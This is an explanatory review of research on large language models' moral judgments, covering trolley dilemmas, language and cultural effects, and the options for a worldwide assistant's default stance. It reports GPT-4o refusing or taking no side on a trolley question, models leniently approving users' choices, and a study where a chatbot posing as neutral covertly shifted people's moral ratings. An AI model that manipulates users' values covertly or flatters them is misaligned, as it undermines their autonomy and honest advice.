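*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 dilemmas: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. The dilemmas included trolley problems, conflicts over loyalty and fairness, and policy questions such as whether to build autonomous weapons. Each model answered every dilemma three times, and Madur used the majority verdict.

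When the models answered without reasoning first, all five gave the same verdict on 79 of the 100 dilemmas. On the other 21, an average of 5.4 of the 10 possible pairs of models agreed. That average implies that about 15 of the 21 split four to one, which leaves six pairs in agreement, and the rest split three to two, which leaves four. At least four of the five models therefore agreed on roughly 94 dilemmas, even though a different company trained each model.

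All five models said it was permissible to divert the trolley in the switch case. People in China are less willing than Westerners to divert it, yet the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen gave the same answer as the American models. Madur asked only in English, so DeepSeek and Qwen might answer differently in Chinese. The models disagreed about footbridge cases and about torturing someone to find a ticking bomb. Some of the agreement between models may come from memorized text, since textbooks and websites discuss the classic dilemmas at length.

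Madur also had the models name the ethical theory behind each answer. Gemini labeled about 59% of its answers utilitarian, while GPT-5.5 labeled 30% to 34% utilitarian and over 40% rule-based. These labels are weak evidence of how a model reached its answer. They matched the ethical vocabulary in the models' written reasoning at least 90% of the time for three models, but only 58% of the time for GPT-5.5. The match rate for Claude was 24%, but only 25 of its reasoning texts contained any of the words Madur looked for.

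Some researchers have suggested that models become more utilitarian as they get better at reasoning. Madur tested this by asking the same models again with their "thinking mode" on, so that they reasoned before answering. This changed the verdict on 1% to 9% of the dilemmas, depending on the model. The share of their own answers that DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 called utilitarian rose by about five percentage points, but chance could explain that.

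### How much does the wording matter?

In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) gave four older OpenAI models the switch and footbridge cases in several wordings, 100 times each. One wording only named the problem before asking "Should I pull the lever?", while another described the whole situation. The table shows how often each model endorsed the sacrifice.

| Percentage of answers endorsing the sacrifice | Switch, named | Switch, described | Footbridge, named | Footbridge, described |
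|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 |
| o3 | 86 | 94 | 5 | 43 |

GPT-4o refused or took no clear side in 69% of its answers to the shorter wording, so a researcher who tried only that wording might have wrongly concluded that it opposes diverting the trolley. Himmelreich attributes the refusals to the request for advice, because GPT-4o almost always said yes when asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. But GPT-4o also said yes every time when Himmelreich described the case, apparently still asking "Should I", so the request for advice can't be the whole explanation.

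GPT-4o-mini called pushing the person off the footbridge permissible 92% of the time, but almost never answered yes to "Should I push?" Those answers could be consistent, since an act can be permissible without being what someone ought to do. But the wording of the question matters when comparing models with human surveys, because a model can seem far more utilitarian when asked what is permissible than when asked for advice.

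GPT-4o's answers also changed over time, even with the same model version and question. It endorsed pulling the lever in 30% of its answers on March 5, 2026, and in 14% nine days later. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters or other software around the model.

Results for one generation of models may therefore be a poor guide to the next. When Krügel and colleagues collected advice from ChatGPT in December 2022, it sometimes recommended pushing the person off the footbridge, but GPT-4o never did in Himmelreich's test. OpenAI has since replaced all four models in the table. Newer models may be more consistent. Madur reworded ten dilemmas, and each of the five models gave the same verdict on both versions at least nine times out of ten, though ten dilemmas are too few to be sure.

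### Do models prefer doing nothing?

ChatGPT, Claude and Llama consistently favoured inaction in moral dilemmas and answered "no" more often than "yes", according to research that Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) likewise argue in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* that models exaggerate human biases.

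These two habits can look like moral principles. In the switch case, leaving the lever alone means both doing nothing and obeying a rule against killing, so a model biased toward inaction will appear to follow the rule. A tendency to say "no" has a similar effect, and it could also make advice depend on how a user phrases the question. Such a model might answer no whether the food bank volunteer asked "Should I break my promise?" or "Should I keep my promise?"

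GPT-4o-mini had the opposite problem. It answered "yes" to the switch case even when Himmelreich reversed what "yes" and "no" meant, so its 100% in the table may reflect a tendency to answer "yes". But it usually answered "no" about pushing someone off the footbridge, so this tendency doesn't explain all its answers.

Other tests don't show a general preference for inaction. All five of Madur's models accepted diverting the trolley. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 12 scenarios, including one in which a hospital director could take his own son off a ventilator to save five patients. Both models switched between utilitarian and rule-based answers depending on the scenario. With so few scenarios, it is hard to tell which details changed the answers.

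The food bank case shows why results from trolley problems may not apply to everyday advice. Keeping the promise means driving a man to hospital, and breaking it means driving food to thirty households. Both choices require action, so a bias towards doing nothing wouldn't favour either.

### Does the answer change with the language?

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, compared models' moral judgments in English and Chinese using everyday conflicts instead of trolley problems. They took 847 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and adapted another 1,048 from a Chinese collection. In one, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model's verdict was against the parents in English but in their favor in Chinese.

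Across 13 models, verdicts were more lenient than people's, and more lenient still when everything was in Chinese. Reddit users judged the person asking to be in the wrong in 54% of the cases, while the models did so in about 40%. For the Chinese cases, the figures were 50% and 30%. An assistant this lenient might approve a trade-off because the user seems to favour it, whether the user's reason is utilitarian or rule-based.

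To find out why the language mattered, Li and colleagues had nine of the models read a case in one language and reason about it in the other. Changing the language of the reasoning shifted the percentage of harsh verdicts by about 7 points on average, roughly twice the 3.5-point shift from changing the language of the case.

The language of the reasoning shifts the average verdict more than the language of the case does, but this difference mostly disappears when individual verdicts are compared. For most models, changing the language of the case reversed about as many verdicts as changing the language of the reasoning. On the Chinese cases, it reversed clearly more for four of the nine models. This is probably because the language of the reasoning pushes most verdicts in the same direction, while the language of the case pushes some in each direction, so its effects largely cancel out in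 the average. A developer who checked only the averages would miss many users who get a different answer.

The models were less severe overall in Chinese than in English, but their moral priorities stayed much the same. The considerations that made a model harsher in English generally made it harsher in Chinese too. Telling models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the difference in severity without removing it. The models also wrote only about a quarter as much reasoning in Chinese, so they may have done less reasoning about each case. Li and colleagues can't say whether other languages would have the same effect.

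### Do models adapt to the people who speak a language?

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that models match people's moral judgments much more closely in some languages than in others. The study tested 13 freely downloadable models in six languages, using dilemmas that speakers of each language had judged. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. These scores should be about equal if models changed their answers to suit local values.

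Farid and colleagues also had another AI classify the written reasoning of one of these models, Qwen3.5-27B. Utilitarian reasoning was the most common kind in every language except Hindi, where rule-based reasoning was more common. They note that this is broadly consistent with research on the importance of duty in South Asia. But the models matched Hindi speakers' judgments worst, and Qwen's reasoning was shorter in Hindi, so it is at least as likely that the models handle Hindi poorly as that they reflect a cultural difference.

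Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, translated 460 Moral Machine dilemmas into 107 languages and gave them to 19 models. Answers varied by language, but most models matched human choices no better in widely spoken languages than in rarer ones. The model closest to human choices, Llama 3.1 70B, matched them better in Luxembourgish than in English.

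The measure compares how often people and models make each choice. If people spare the larger group 75% of the time and a model spares it every time, the model is 25 percentage points off, even though it always gives the majority's answer. This is partly why GPT-4o-mini, which tended to make the same choice every time, scored badly. A low score is a problem for anyone using a model to imitate a population, but a user asking for one piece of advice might not mind.

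Some of the variation between languages may also come from how the dilemmas are worded. Jin and colleagues gave two Llama models five wordings of each dilemma in each of 14 languages. In about a quarter of cases, fewer than four of the five wordings got the same answer. Studies that compare languages should therefore check how much rewording a question within one language changes the answers.

Many models refused to choose between people by gender but readily chose to save more lives. This is close to what Bigman and Gray's participants wanted from driverless cars when equal treatment was an option. To get an answer to every question, Jin and colleagues wrote the start of the models' replies, which pushed the models to pick someone. The results therefore show which choices the models favored when pushed to choose, not what they would have told an ordinary user.

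### How do model answers compare with national surveys?

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, compared GPT-4o-mini's answers with those of people around the world in the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, which ask whether various actions can be justified. The model rated 13 actions from the surveys, in the surveys' languages, from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Its answers were closest to public opinion in English-speaking and Western European countries.

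The gap between the model's answers and people's depended on the subject. The model condemned tax cheating, fare dodging, bribery and false benefit claims almost completely in every language, and more strongly than people in most countries did. It was generally more accepting of political violence than people were, and its answers about political violence varied more between countries than people's did.

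On personal matters such as divorce, abortion and homosexuality, the model's answers stayed close to those of Western publics in every language. Vicario and colleagues write that this made the model stricter than people in non-Western countries, but they also report that Western publics are more accepting of these things, which would make the model less strict. The evidence that its answers clustered around Western values is therefore clearer than the evidence on whether it was stricter or more accepting than people elsewhere.

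The answers to these questions suggest that a model's approach can depend on the topic, although the questions don't describe trade-offs. GPT-4o-mini endorsed killing one person to save five in the switch case but treated dodging a fare as almost never justifiable. A volunteer who asked about skipping a bus fare to reach flooded households might get more rule-based advice than the trolley results suggest, but none of these studies tested that.

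The comparison also shows why language is a poor substitute for country. The surveys used only Spanish in Argentina, Mexico and Peru, so the method gave all three countries the same model scores, regardless of how people there answered. An assistant that adapted only to language would treat users in all three countries the same way.

### Do models know what people in other countries value?

An assistant could instead try to work out what people in the user's country believe. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, asked models to estimate the moral values of 48 nations and compared the estimates with survey answers from 90,802 people. The models were more accurate about Western societies and especially inaccurate about the Middle East. Their full paper concludes that models "stereotype the moral values of non-Western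 populations in predictable ways", according to UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*.

According to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), researchers asked several OpenAI models how the average person in each country would answer questions about six moral values, including care, equality, loyalty and purity. The models overestimated how much people in countries such as the United States and Australia cared about morality overall, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The researchers then surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English isn't the main language, and questioned the models in the local languages. The models still underestimated moral concern in non-Western populations.

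Differences in how people in each country use rating scales might explain part of this error, because a model could judge people's values correctly and still predict ratings that were too low. But these differences should affect all six values about equally, so they probably don't explain why the models underestimated equality and purity in particular.

*EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) seems more encouraging. It tested how well 20 models could predict national attitudes to topics such as divorce and political violence. The best models' predictions had a correlation of about 0.90 with the World Values Survey. Averaged over all the models, the correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest of the world.

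A correlation of 0.90 is less impressive than it sounds because it is calculated across countries and topics together. If people nearly everywhere accept divorce more readily than bribery, a model could get a high correlation by giving the same answers for every country. A high correlation can also occur despite the errors Zewail and colleagues found, because underestimating all of a country's ratings by the same amount doesn't lower the correlation within that country.

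Apparent progress between generations of models could easily come from a change in the test. In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) found that older and smaller models often had correlations near or below zero, while GPT-4o did much better. But they also reported a correlation of only 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B. In *EvalMORAAL*, the same model reached 0.66 on the same survey with a similar scoring method, and 0.75 when it reasoned briefly before giving a rating.

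Even an accurate estimate of national opinion would be little help in predicting a particular user's view, because most disagreement about sacrifice is between people in the same country.

### What do developers tell their models to do?

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it "our formal framework for model behavior". The April 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), has since been replaced. Its goals included empowering users, preventing serious harm, and protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm". It said these goals can conflict and told models to follow a "chain of command". This helps a model decide whose instructions come first, but it doesn't settle whether a volunteer should break a promise in order to feed thirty households.

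*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists many of the more specific rules from the February 2025 version, including "Assume an objective point of view", "Don't be sycophantic" and "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". A model following these rules might ask the volunteer whether anyone else has a van, set out the case for each choice, and avoid simply approving whichever choice she seemed to prefer. None of these rules favours utilitarian or rule-based advice, and none clearly forbids a recommendation.

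Published rules also don't guarantee that models will follow them. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI reported that its models followed the rules better than its best system had the previous May, but still had significant room to improve. Himmelreich's results show how hard it can be for outsiders to check whether a model follows its rules, since its answers can change within days while its name and version stay the same.

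Anthropic trains Claude using a written set of principles it calls a constitution. Barabadi and colleagues say this training guides the model to correct itself and to avoid dangerous, biased or unethical content. Like OpenAI's rules, a principle against unethical content doesn't specify what a model should say when people disagree about which option is ethical.

Models from different companies can take opposite sides on moral trade-offs. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes asking models whether an internet company should charge poor rural communities less than wealthy urban ones. Claude Opus 4 strongly supported lower prices for the poorer communities, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 emphasised profitability. So two people in the same town who ask the same question in the same language could get opposite advice because they use different assistants.

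## What default stance should an assistant used worldwide take?

The advice people trust isn't necessarily the advice an assistant should give, and developers' published rules leave most moral trade-offs open. A company has five main options. Its assistant could take the same stance with everyone, follow the majority view in each user's country, adapt to the individual, set out the competing considerations without giving a verdict, or decline to recommend anything.

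Suppose an employee finds out that a colleague has been padding his expense claims. The amounts are small, but if the fraud came to light, the firm's main client would leave and ten people would lose their jobs. She asks an assistant whether to report him. A utilitarian would advise her to keep quiet, provided that losing ten jobs is worse than whatever might follow from ignoring the fraud. Rule-based advice would be to report him whatever the consequences, because she has a duty not to cover up dishonesty.

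Research on pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI models to serve people with differing values, offers a way to compare the options. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three kinds of pluralistic model:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
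- A steerable model answers from whatever perspective someone gives it, such as a culture or an ethical theory.
- A distributional model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do.

A distributional model would make a strange adviser. In a country where 60% of people would keep quiet about the fraud, it would tell six out of ten employees to keep quiet and the other four to report it. Sorensen and colleagues think it is mainly useful for simulating populations, for example to try out a survey. A more sensible way for an assistant to follow national opinion would be to give everyone in a country the majority's answer, which is a form of steering.

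### One stance for everyone

If an assistant takes a single stance worldwide, two people in the same situation get the same answer, wherever they live and whatever the assistant guesses about them. Outsiders can also test and criticize one stance more easily than a hundred local ones. Barabadi and colleagues suggest that machines could follow two of Kant's principles, treating people as ends in themselves and following rules that could apply to everyone. They think this might protect human dignity as non-negotiable, "especially in cross-cultural contexts". An assistant built this way would probably tell the employee to report the fraud, because nobody could trust an expense claim if everyone hid fraud whenever jobs were at risk.

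Others have hoped that machines would reason better than we do. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) traces this view to Dietrich and Gips. Dietrich expected machines to become vastly superior moral reasoners. Gips more modestly suggested that people could take guidance from machines because machines are tireless, impartial and consistent.

But an impartial machine still needs a moral theory to apply, and Myers and Everett point out that it is far from clear which theory that should be. Nor can a company always find the answer by adding up what people want. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) notes that combining many conflicting values into one ranking has well-known limits. Suppose the employee could report the colleague, confront him privately or keep quiet, and that users divide equally into three groups:

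| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report | Confront | Keep quiet |
| 2 | Confront | Keep quiet | Report |
| 3 | Keep quiet | Report | Confront |

Two thirds of users prefer reporting to confronting, two thirds prefer confronting to keeping quiet, and two thirds prefer keeping quiet to reporting. So whichever option the assistant recommends, most users would have preferred a particular alternative.

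Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that only part of an assistant's default stance has to be universal. They propose a minimum standard for use everywhere, which is that an assistant should try to solve the user's problem competently, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. Beyond that minimum, they leave room for people to make different trade-offs.

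On this view, an assistant in any country would refuse to help the employee forge receipts, even where most people tolerate padded expenses. It also couldn't exaggerate the fraud to get her to report it, because Kazeev and Phan rule out lying to users for their own good. If the law required her to report it, as it might if she were an auditor, the assistant would have to tell her so. Otherwise, the floor would presumably leave the choice open. The floor therefore makes a single stance easier to defend but doesn't answer the employee's question.

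People may also find it easier to accept an assistant that applies shared minimum moral standards than one that gives everyone the same answer to a moral trade-off. In an experiment with 302 participants, *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found that people were more willing to have an AI check compliance with moral standards than make moral decisions.

### A stance for each country

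Any single default stance reflects some group's values. Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) object in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* that a model used around the world gives everyone advice based on one population's values. The argument for adapting the stance to each society is that people in Jakarta or Lagos have as much claim as people in California to advice that reflects their own society's values.

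Dao-Sy and colleagues also built a system that does this. For each country, they used the World Values Survey to write four short profiles: a young person, a middle-aged person, an older person and the country as a whole. A model answers each driverless car dilemma once as each of the four, and the system moves the model's usual answer towards the average of those four answers. The system also moves each answer towards earlier answers for the same country. In tests on 20 countries, the system brought six of seven models 10% to 24% closer to the choices people had made in the Moral Machine, and the seventh 3% closer.

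However, knowing the country contributed surprisingly little to this improvement. The system reduced one model's distance from people's choices by about 0.09, and giving the model the profile of a random country, or of the most different country, raised that distance by only 0.001 to 0.003. For a larger model, the system reduced the distance by about 0.07, and the wrong profile raised it by about 0.02. Part of the improvement may have come from making the models' answers less extreme, since less extreme answers score better under the scoring method.

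Even perfectly matching the default stance to each country would help less than one might expect. In a hypothetical case with two equally populous countries, 60% of people in country A and 45% in country B want utilitarian advice about the fraud, and everyone else wants rule-based advice.

| Percentage disappointed (invented) | Country A | Country B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian advice in both | 40 | 55 | 47.5 |
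| Rule-based advice in both | 60 | 45 | 52.5 |
| The majority's choice in each | 40 | 45 | 42.5 |

An assistant that follows each country's majority view disappoints 42.5% of people on average, compared with 47.5% for one that gives utilitarian advice everywhere. The difference is only five percentage points because most of the disagreement is within countries.

Matching each country's majority doesn't help the minority in country A, where 40% of people get advice they don't want either way. In country B, it pleases 55% of people but disappoints the other 45%, who had been getting the advice they wanted. If the same people are in the minority on question after question, as members of a small religion might be, the assistant will keep giving them the answers the majority prefers.

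The gain from matching also depends on measuring opinion accurately. If 52% of people in country B wanted utilitarian advice but a survey wrongly found 45%, matching would disappoint more people than the utilitarian default. Today's models often misjudge what people outside the West value, so they could easily make mistakes of this size.

Dao-Sy and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They call country a coarse proxy for culture and write that their system "must never infer a person's values from their nationality". They suggest building profiles of regions or communities instead, and having the system hold back when people within a country disagree strongly. This would reduce the problem for minorities, but it moves away from matching whole countries.

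A user's country matters much more for the facts. The employee needs to know whether the law protects people who report fraud, whether she could be liable for staying silent, and what support the ten workers would get if they lost their jobs. An assistant can use her location to answer these questions without assuming that she shares her neighbours' values.

### A stance for each person

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) proposed software that would tell users what they should do given their own principles. They started from the philosopher Roderick Firth's idea of an ideal observer, who knows all the relevant facts and judges them consistently and without bias. Firth's observer reaches the same verdict whoever asks, whereas the software's advice would depend on the user's principles.

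Such an advisor might ask the employee how much weight she gives to honesty, loyalty and people's livelihoods. If she were a strict utilitarian, the advisor would recommend the option with the best expected consequences overall. If she thought some duties mattered regardless of consequences, it would take those duties into account too. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that this respects people's autonomy and helps them live up to standards they already hold but often fail to meet.

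Adapting to each user could also disappoint far fewer people than matching by country. With the invented figures above, it would do better than country matching if the assistant correctly identified what more than 57.5% of users wanted. Asking each user one or two questions might well be enough.

The difficulty is that people's principles can be bad, confused or convenient. For example, the employee may stress honest accounting because she dislikes her colleague. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) asks what such an advisor should do when the user's principles are inadmissible. One answer is to have experts build in limits, as Giubilini and Savulescu's design does, according to Landes and colleagues.

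Limits don't help when a user's principles are acceptable but unexamined. In *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, Leuenberger (2025) worries that a personalized advisor would project a person's existing commitments into the future and leave them less room to develop morally, according to a summary by Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*. Leuenberger prefers a general advisor that exposes users to competing views.

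Defenders of personalization have responded by proposing less obedient advisors. Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, imagine a model trained on a person's writing, conversations and perhaps behavior, which would pick up changes in their values. They admit that nobody yet knows whether this would work. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, wants the advisor to confront users with gaps between their stated values, the values they aspire to and their behavior. For example, it might point out to the employee that she padded her own expenses last year.

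An advisor that knows someone this well could also manipulate them. In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), Queloz raises the related political objection that personalized advice can turn an injustice into a personal challenge. If employees who report fraud routinely lose their jobs, an advisor that helps one employee find the courage to report it may distract her from the lack of legal protection. Queloz argues that people should be able to challenge an advisor's norms in public, which is hard when everyone's advisor follows different ones.

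### The considerations without a verdict

The assistant could instead help the employee think through the problem. It might explain what she owes her employer and the ten workers, and ask how sure she is that the client would leave. It could point out that the fraud may grow, or be discovered later and lead to more job losses. It could also mention options between reporting and silence, such as giving the colleague a week to repay the money and confess.

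This is the Overton-pluralistic approach, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest advice-giving as one of its main uses. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai defend something similar. They distinguish authority machines, which tell people what to do, from inspiration machines, which help people work it out. They favour Lara and Deckers's idea of a Socratic advisor, which would question the user's reasons, point out contradictions and supply missing facts. They worry that people who hand their moral decisions to an AI will lose the ability to make them, much as drivers who always follow a navigation app don't learn the roads.

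John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* gives an older argument for hearing the other side, which Hohnen-Ford and colleagues use as the basis for a prototype chatbot that argues against the user's view on divisive issues. Mill argued that an opposing view may be right, that it may be partly true even if it is mostly wrong, and that answering even an entirely wrong view helps people understand their own. An employee who had already decided to keep quiet would benefit from hearing the case for reporting even if she didn't change her mind.

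Many users would find this frustrating, since the employee asked what to do and got a long discussion instead of an answer. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) argues that the cautious advice typical of today's models is less forceful than any actual community would expect advice to be. A priest, a union representative and a grandmother might disagree about the fraud, but each would probably give her a definite answer.

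A list of considerations can also steer people without appearing to. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers told a chatbot to act as an ethics coach with a "neutral position" while secretly pushing people's ratings of immoral acts up or down. To make people judge an act more harshly, the chatbot used only questions and comparisons to emphasize matters such as irreversible consequences. An assistant that asked the employee five questions about the ten workers and one about honesty could have the same effect, even if nobody intended it.

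Still, that chatbot had instructions to persuade, and developers can test an assistant for balance. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) measures whether people with opposing views approve of the same answer. People who approved of an answer also tended to trust the AI and want to use it again, so a balanced assistant needn't be unpopular. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that teaches even a single small model to present several perspectives, so balance needn't be expensive either.

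The assistant can also answer the complaint about vagueness more simply, by giving a verdict in some cases. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of models' moral reasoning, mostly calls for an adviser to clarify the options, but it can call for a definite answer when all reasonable arguments lead to the same conclusion. If the colleague were stealing from patients' medicine budgets, the assistant should tell the employee to report him. Presenting silence as equally reasonable would be false balance, a risk that Sorensen and colleagues also raise.

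An assistant could also give its own view if the employee still wanted one after hearing the considerations. That would bring back some of the influence this approach is meant to avoid, but she would at least know enough to disagree with the assistant. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) adds the condition that an assistant should change its position because it hears a good reason, not because the user pushes.

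### Declining to recommend

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) argue in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* that chatbots shouldn't give moral advice because they aren't moral agents. They want chatbots to decline whenever an answer requires a moral stance, but ideally to give arguments on both sides. Under a stricter version, the chatbot would tell the employee only that the decision is hers, and perhaps suggest that she talk to a lawyer or someone she trusts.

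The argument for this gets stronger as people rely more on AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes real conversations, some more than 200 exchanges long, in which an AI acted as a moral arbiter on spending, dating, careers and other personal matters. Users repeatedly asked whether what they were doing was okay, and often adopted the AI's judgments as their own. A human friend might have tired of the question and told them to decide for themselves.

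Yet refusing to answer also has effects. An employee who gets no help may well do nothing, which in this case is what a utilitarian advisor would have recommended. She may also have nobody else to ask, since she can hardly discuss the problem with her coworkers. Many people ask a chatbot for advice because they can't afford a lawyer.

Krügel and colleagues also doubt that refusal would work reliably. A chatbot can learn to recognize the trolley problem, but everyday dilemmas are subtle, and users won't notice when it misses one. The employee might ask only for help with a friendly email reminding her colleague to check his receipts. By writing the email, the assistant would help her handle the fraud quietly without anyone raising the moral question.

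A defender could reasonably reply that the assistant can explain the law, the reporting procedure and where to get advice without giving a verdict, but this makes the option similar to setting out the considerations. Kazeev and Phan treat refusal as a fallback for cases where an assistant can't help without being inaccurate, dishonest or unlawful, and the employee's request isn't one of those.

### When should popular preference decide?

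Even if a good survey found that most people in a country wanted utilitarian advice from AI, it wouldn't follow that an assistant should give it. That conclusion also requires the premise that an assistant should give the kind of moral advice most people want, which no survey can establish.

The premise is most plausible when the choice mainly affects the people who were asked. If most users want short answers, or want an assistant to ask questions before giving an opinion, a designer has little reason to overrule them. The premise is much less plausible when the advice affects others. The ten workers and whoever is paying for the false expenses have a stake in what the assistant tells the employee, but a survey of users covers only what people want when they are the ones using the assistant.

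Preferences also count for less when they rest on false beliefs or when people would reject them on reflection. Kazeev and Phan point out that people say they want honest AI but tend to reward answers that agree with them. They also note that people in some places see bribery as an ordinary way to get things done. An assistant that followed local preferences there would help bribery continue, including bribes from people who can't afford them.

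Some researchers give the public a larger role. Zarinah Agnew, research director at the Collective Intelligence Project, describes using Global Dialogues surveys as "ground truth" for testing models. So far, this mainly means checking whether models accurately predict what different groups think. Even if a model passed such a test perfectly, its developer would still have to decide whether to act on the predictions.

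*Positive Alignment* (2026) takes a middle course, arguing that an assistant should meet standards suited to its social role and that the people affected should help set those standards through fair deliberation. Similarly, the public has a say in what doctors owe their patients, even though patients don't vote on what a doctor should tell them. In the fraud case, the ten workers' interests would count even if none of them used the assistant. Kazeev and Phan object that a fair procedure may endorse unacceptable values if the people deliberating hold them. Their objection is a reason to add minimum standards that deliberation can't override, but it doesn't justify leaving the public out.

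Unpopular advice can also be right. Myers and Everett note that utilitarian advisors may struggle to win acceptance "however normatively justifiable" their principles are. If utilitarianism were correct, people's distrust would be a practical problem for the company, but it wouldn't make the advice wrong.

Relativists and universalists disagree about whether there is a correct answer at all. A relativist thinks that moral claims are true or false only relative to some set of standards, such as those of a society. If country A's standards permit silence about small frauds, then the employee does nothing wrong there by keeping quiet. This seems to give some support to matching by country, but the employee also belongs to a profession, a family and perhaps a religion, and relativism alone doesn't determine which of their standards apply. A 60% majority in a survey also doesn't amount to a shared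 standard. A relativist who looks to each person's own principles would be closer to Giubilini and Savulescu, who call their advisor "quasi-relativistic".

Universalists think that some moral claims are true for everyone, whatever people believe, but they needn't want an assistant to give the same advice everywhere. Losing a job does more harm where there is no unemployment support, so a utilitarian applying the same principle could advise someone to report misconduct at work in one country and to stay silent in another. Universalists can also be unsure which principles are correct, which is a good reason not to base everyone's advice on one company's guess.

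The fact that people's values change is a strong reason for an advisor to listen, but it doesn't refute universalism. Critics of fixed principles often appeal to such change, and *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes the objection that experience, culture and changing social norms continually shape people's moral values. But people's beliefs about slavery also changed, and most universalists would say that slavery was wrong all along.

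### What happens when millions get the same advice

An assistant with a consistent leaning pushes all its users in the same direction, whereas a human adviser with odd views affects only a few people, and another adviser may lean the other way. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) describes the risk of value homogenization, in which AI models consistently amplify some values and suppress others.

A chatbot's influence on people's moral leanings can last for at least two weeks. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with either a rule-based or a utilitarian chatbot. The researchers scored people's rule-based and utilitarian leanings separately. Each chatbot strengthened the leaning it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. Two weeks later, without the chatbot, both groups were still above their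 starting points, though the rule-based group had slipped back somewhat. Discussing 20 dilemmas in a row is far more intensive than asking one question about a colleague, so ordinary use might have a much weaker effect. But people who use an assistant for years could have many such conversations.

Today's models seem to draw on a narrower range of values than people do. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' advice on real dilemmas with people's judgments. The models matched people well when most people agreed, but when people were divided, the models missed much of the variety in their judgments and relied on a smaller set of values. Even an assistant that gives no verdict could therefore lead millions of users to weigh the same few considerations.

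Switching to a competitor's assistant may not help much. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports in its title that US values persist in Chinese models. But *Recognition Without Authorization* cites research that found little agreement between models on everyday dilemmas. Competing assistants might therefore preserve some diversity, though perhaps not the diversity that existed before.

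Less moral diversity isn't always a loss. If assistants persuaded everyone that bribery was wrong, few people would miss the disagreement. But Mill argued that we often can't tell in advance which minority views are worth keeping, and *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) warns that each reduction in diversity looks small while the effects add up.

An assistant that adopts each country's majority view avoids spreading one view worldwide, but it can entrench local prejudice. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) warns that copying a population's views may amplify its existing biases. Suppose most people in a country would report a small fraud by someone from a despised minority but forgive the same fraud by anyone else. An assistant that followed the majority would pass this double standard on to users who never held it.

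Advice can also change the opinions a company cites to justify that advice. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* raises the possibility that a model picks up its users' moral leanings and then reinforces them through its advice. In the invented case of countries A and B, suppose the assistant's advice persuades one in ten people who disagree with it.

| Percentage who want utilitarian advice (invented) | Country A | Country B |
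|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 45 |
| After each country gets its majority's choice | 64 | 40.5 |
| After both countries get utilitarian advice | 64 | 50.5 |

Matching makes each country more uniform and widens the gap between them from 15 points to 23.5. A utilitarian default narrows the gap slightly, to 13.5 points, but turns the minority in country B into a majority. The company could then survey country B and truthfully report that most people there want its default.
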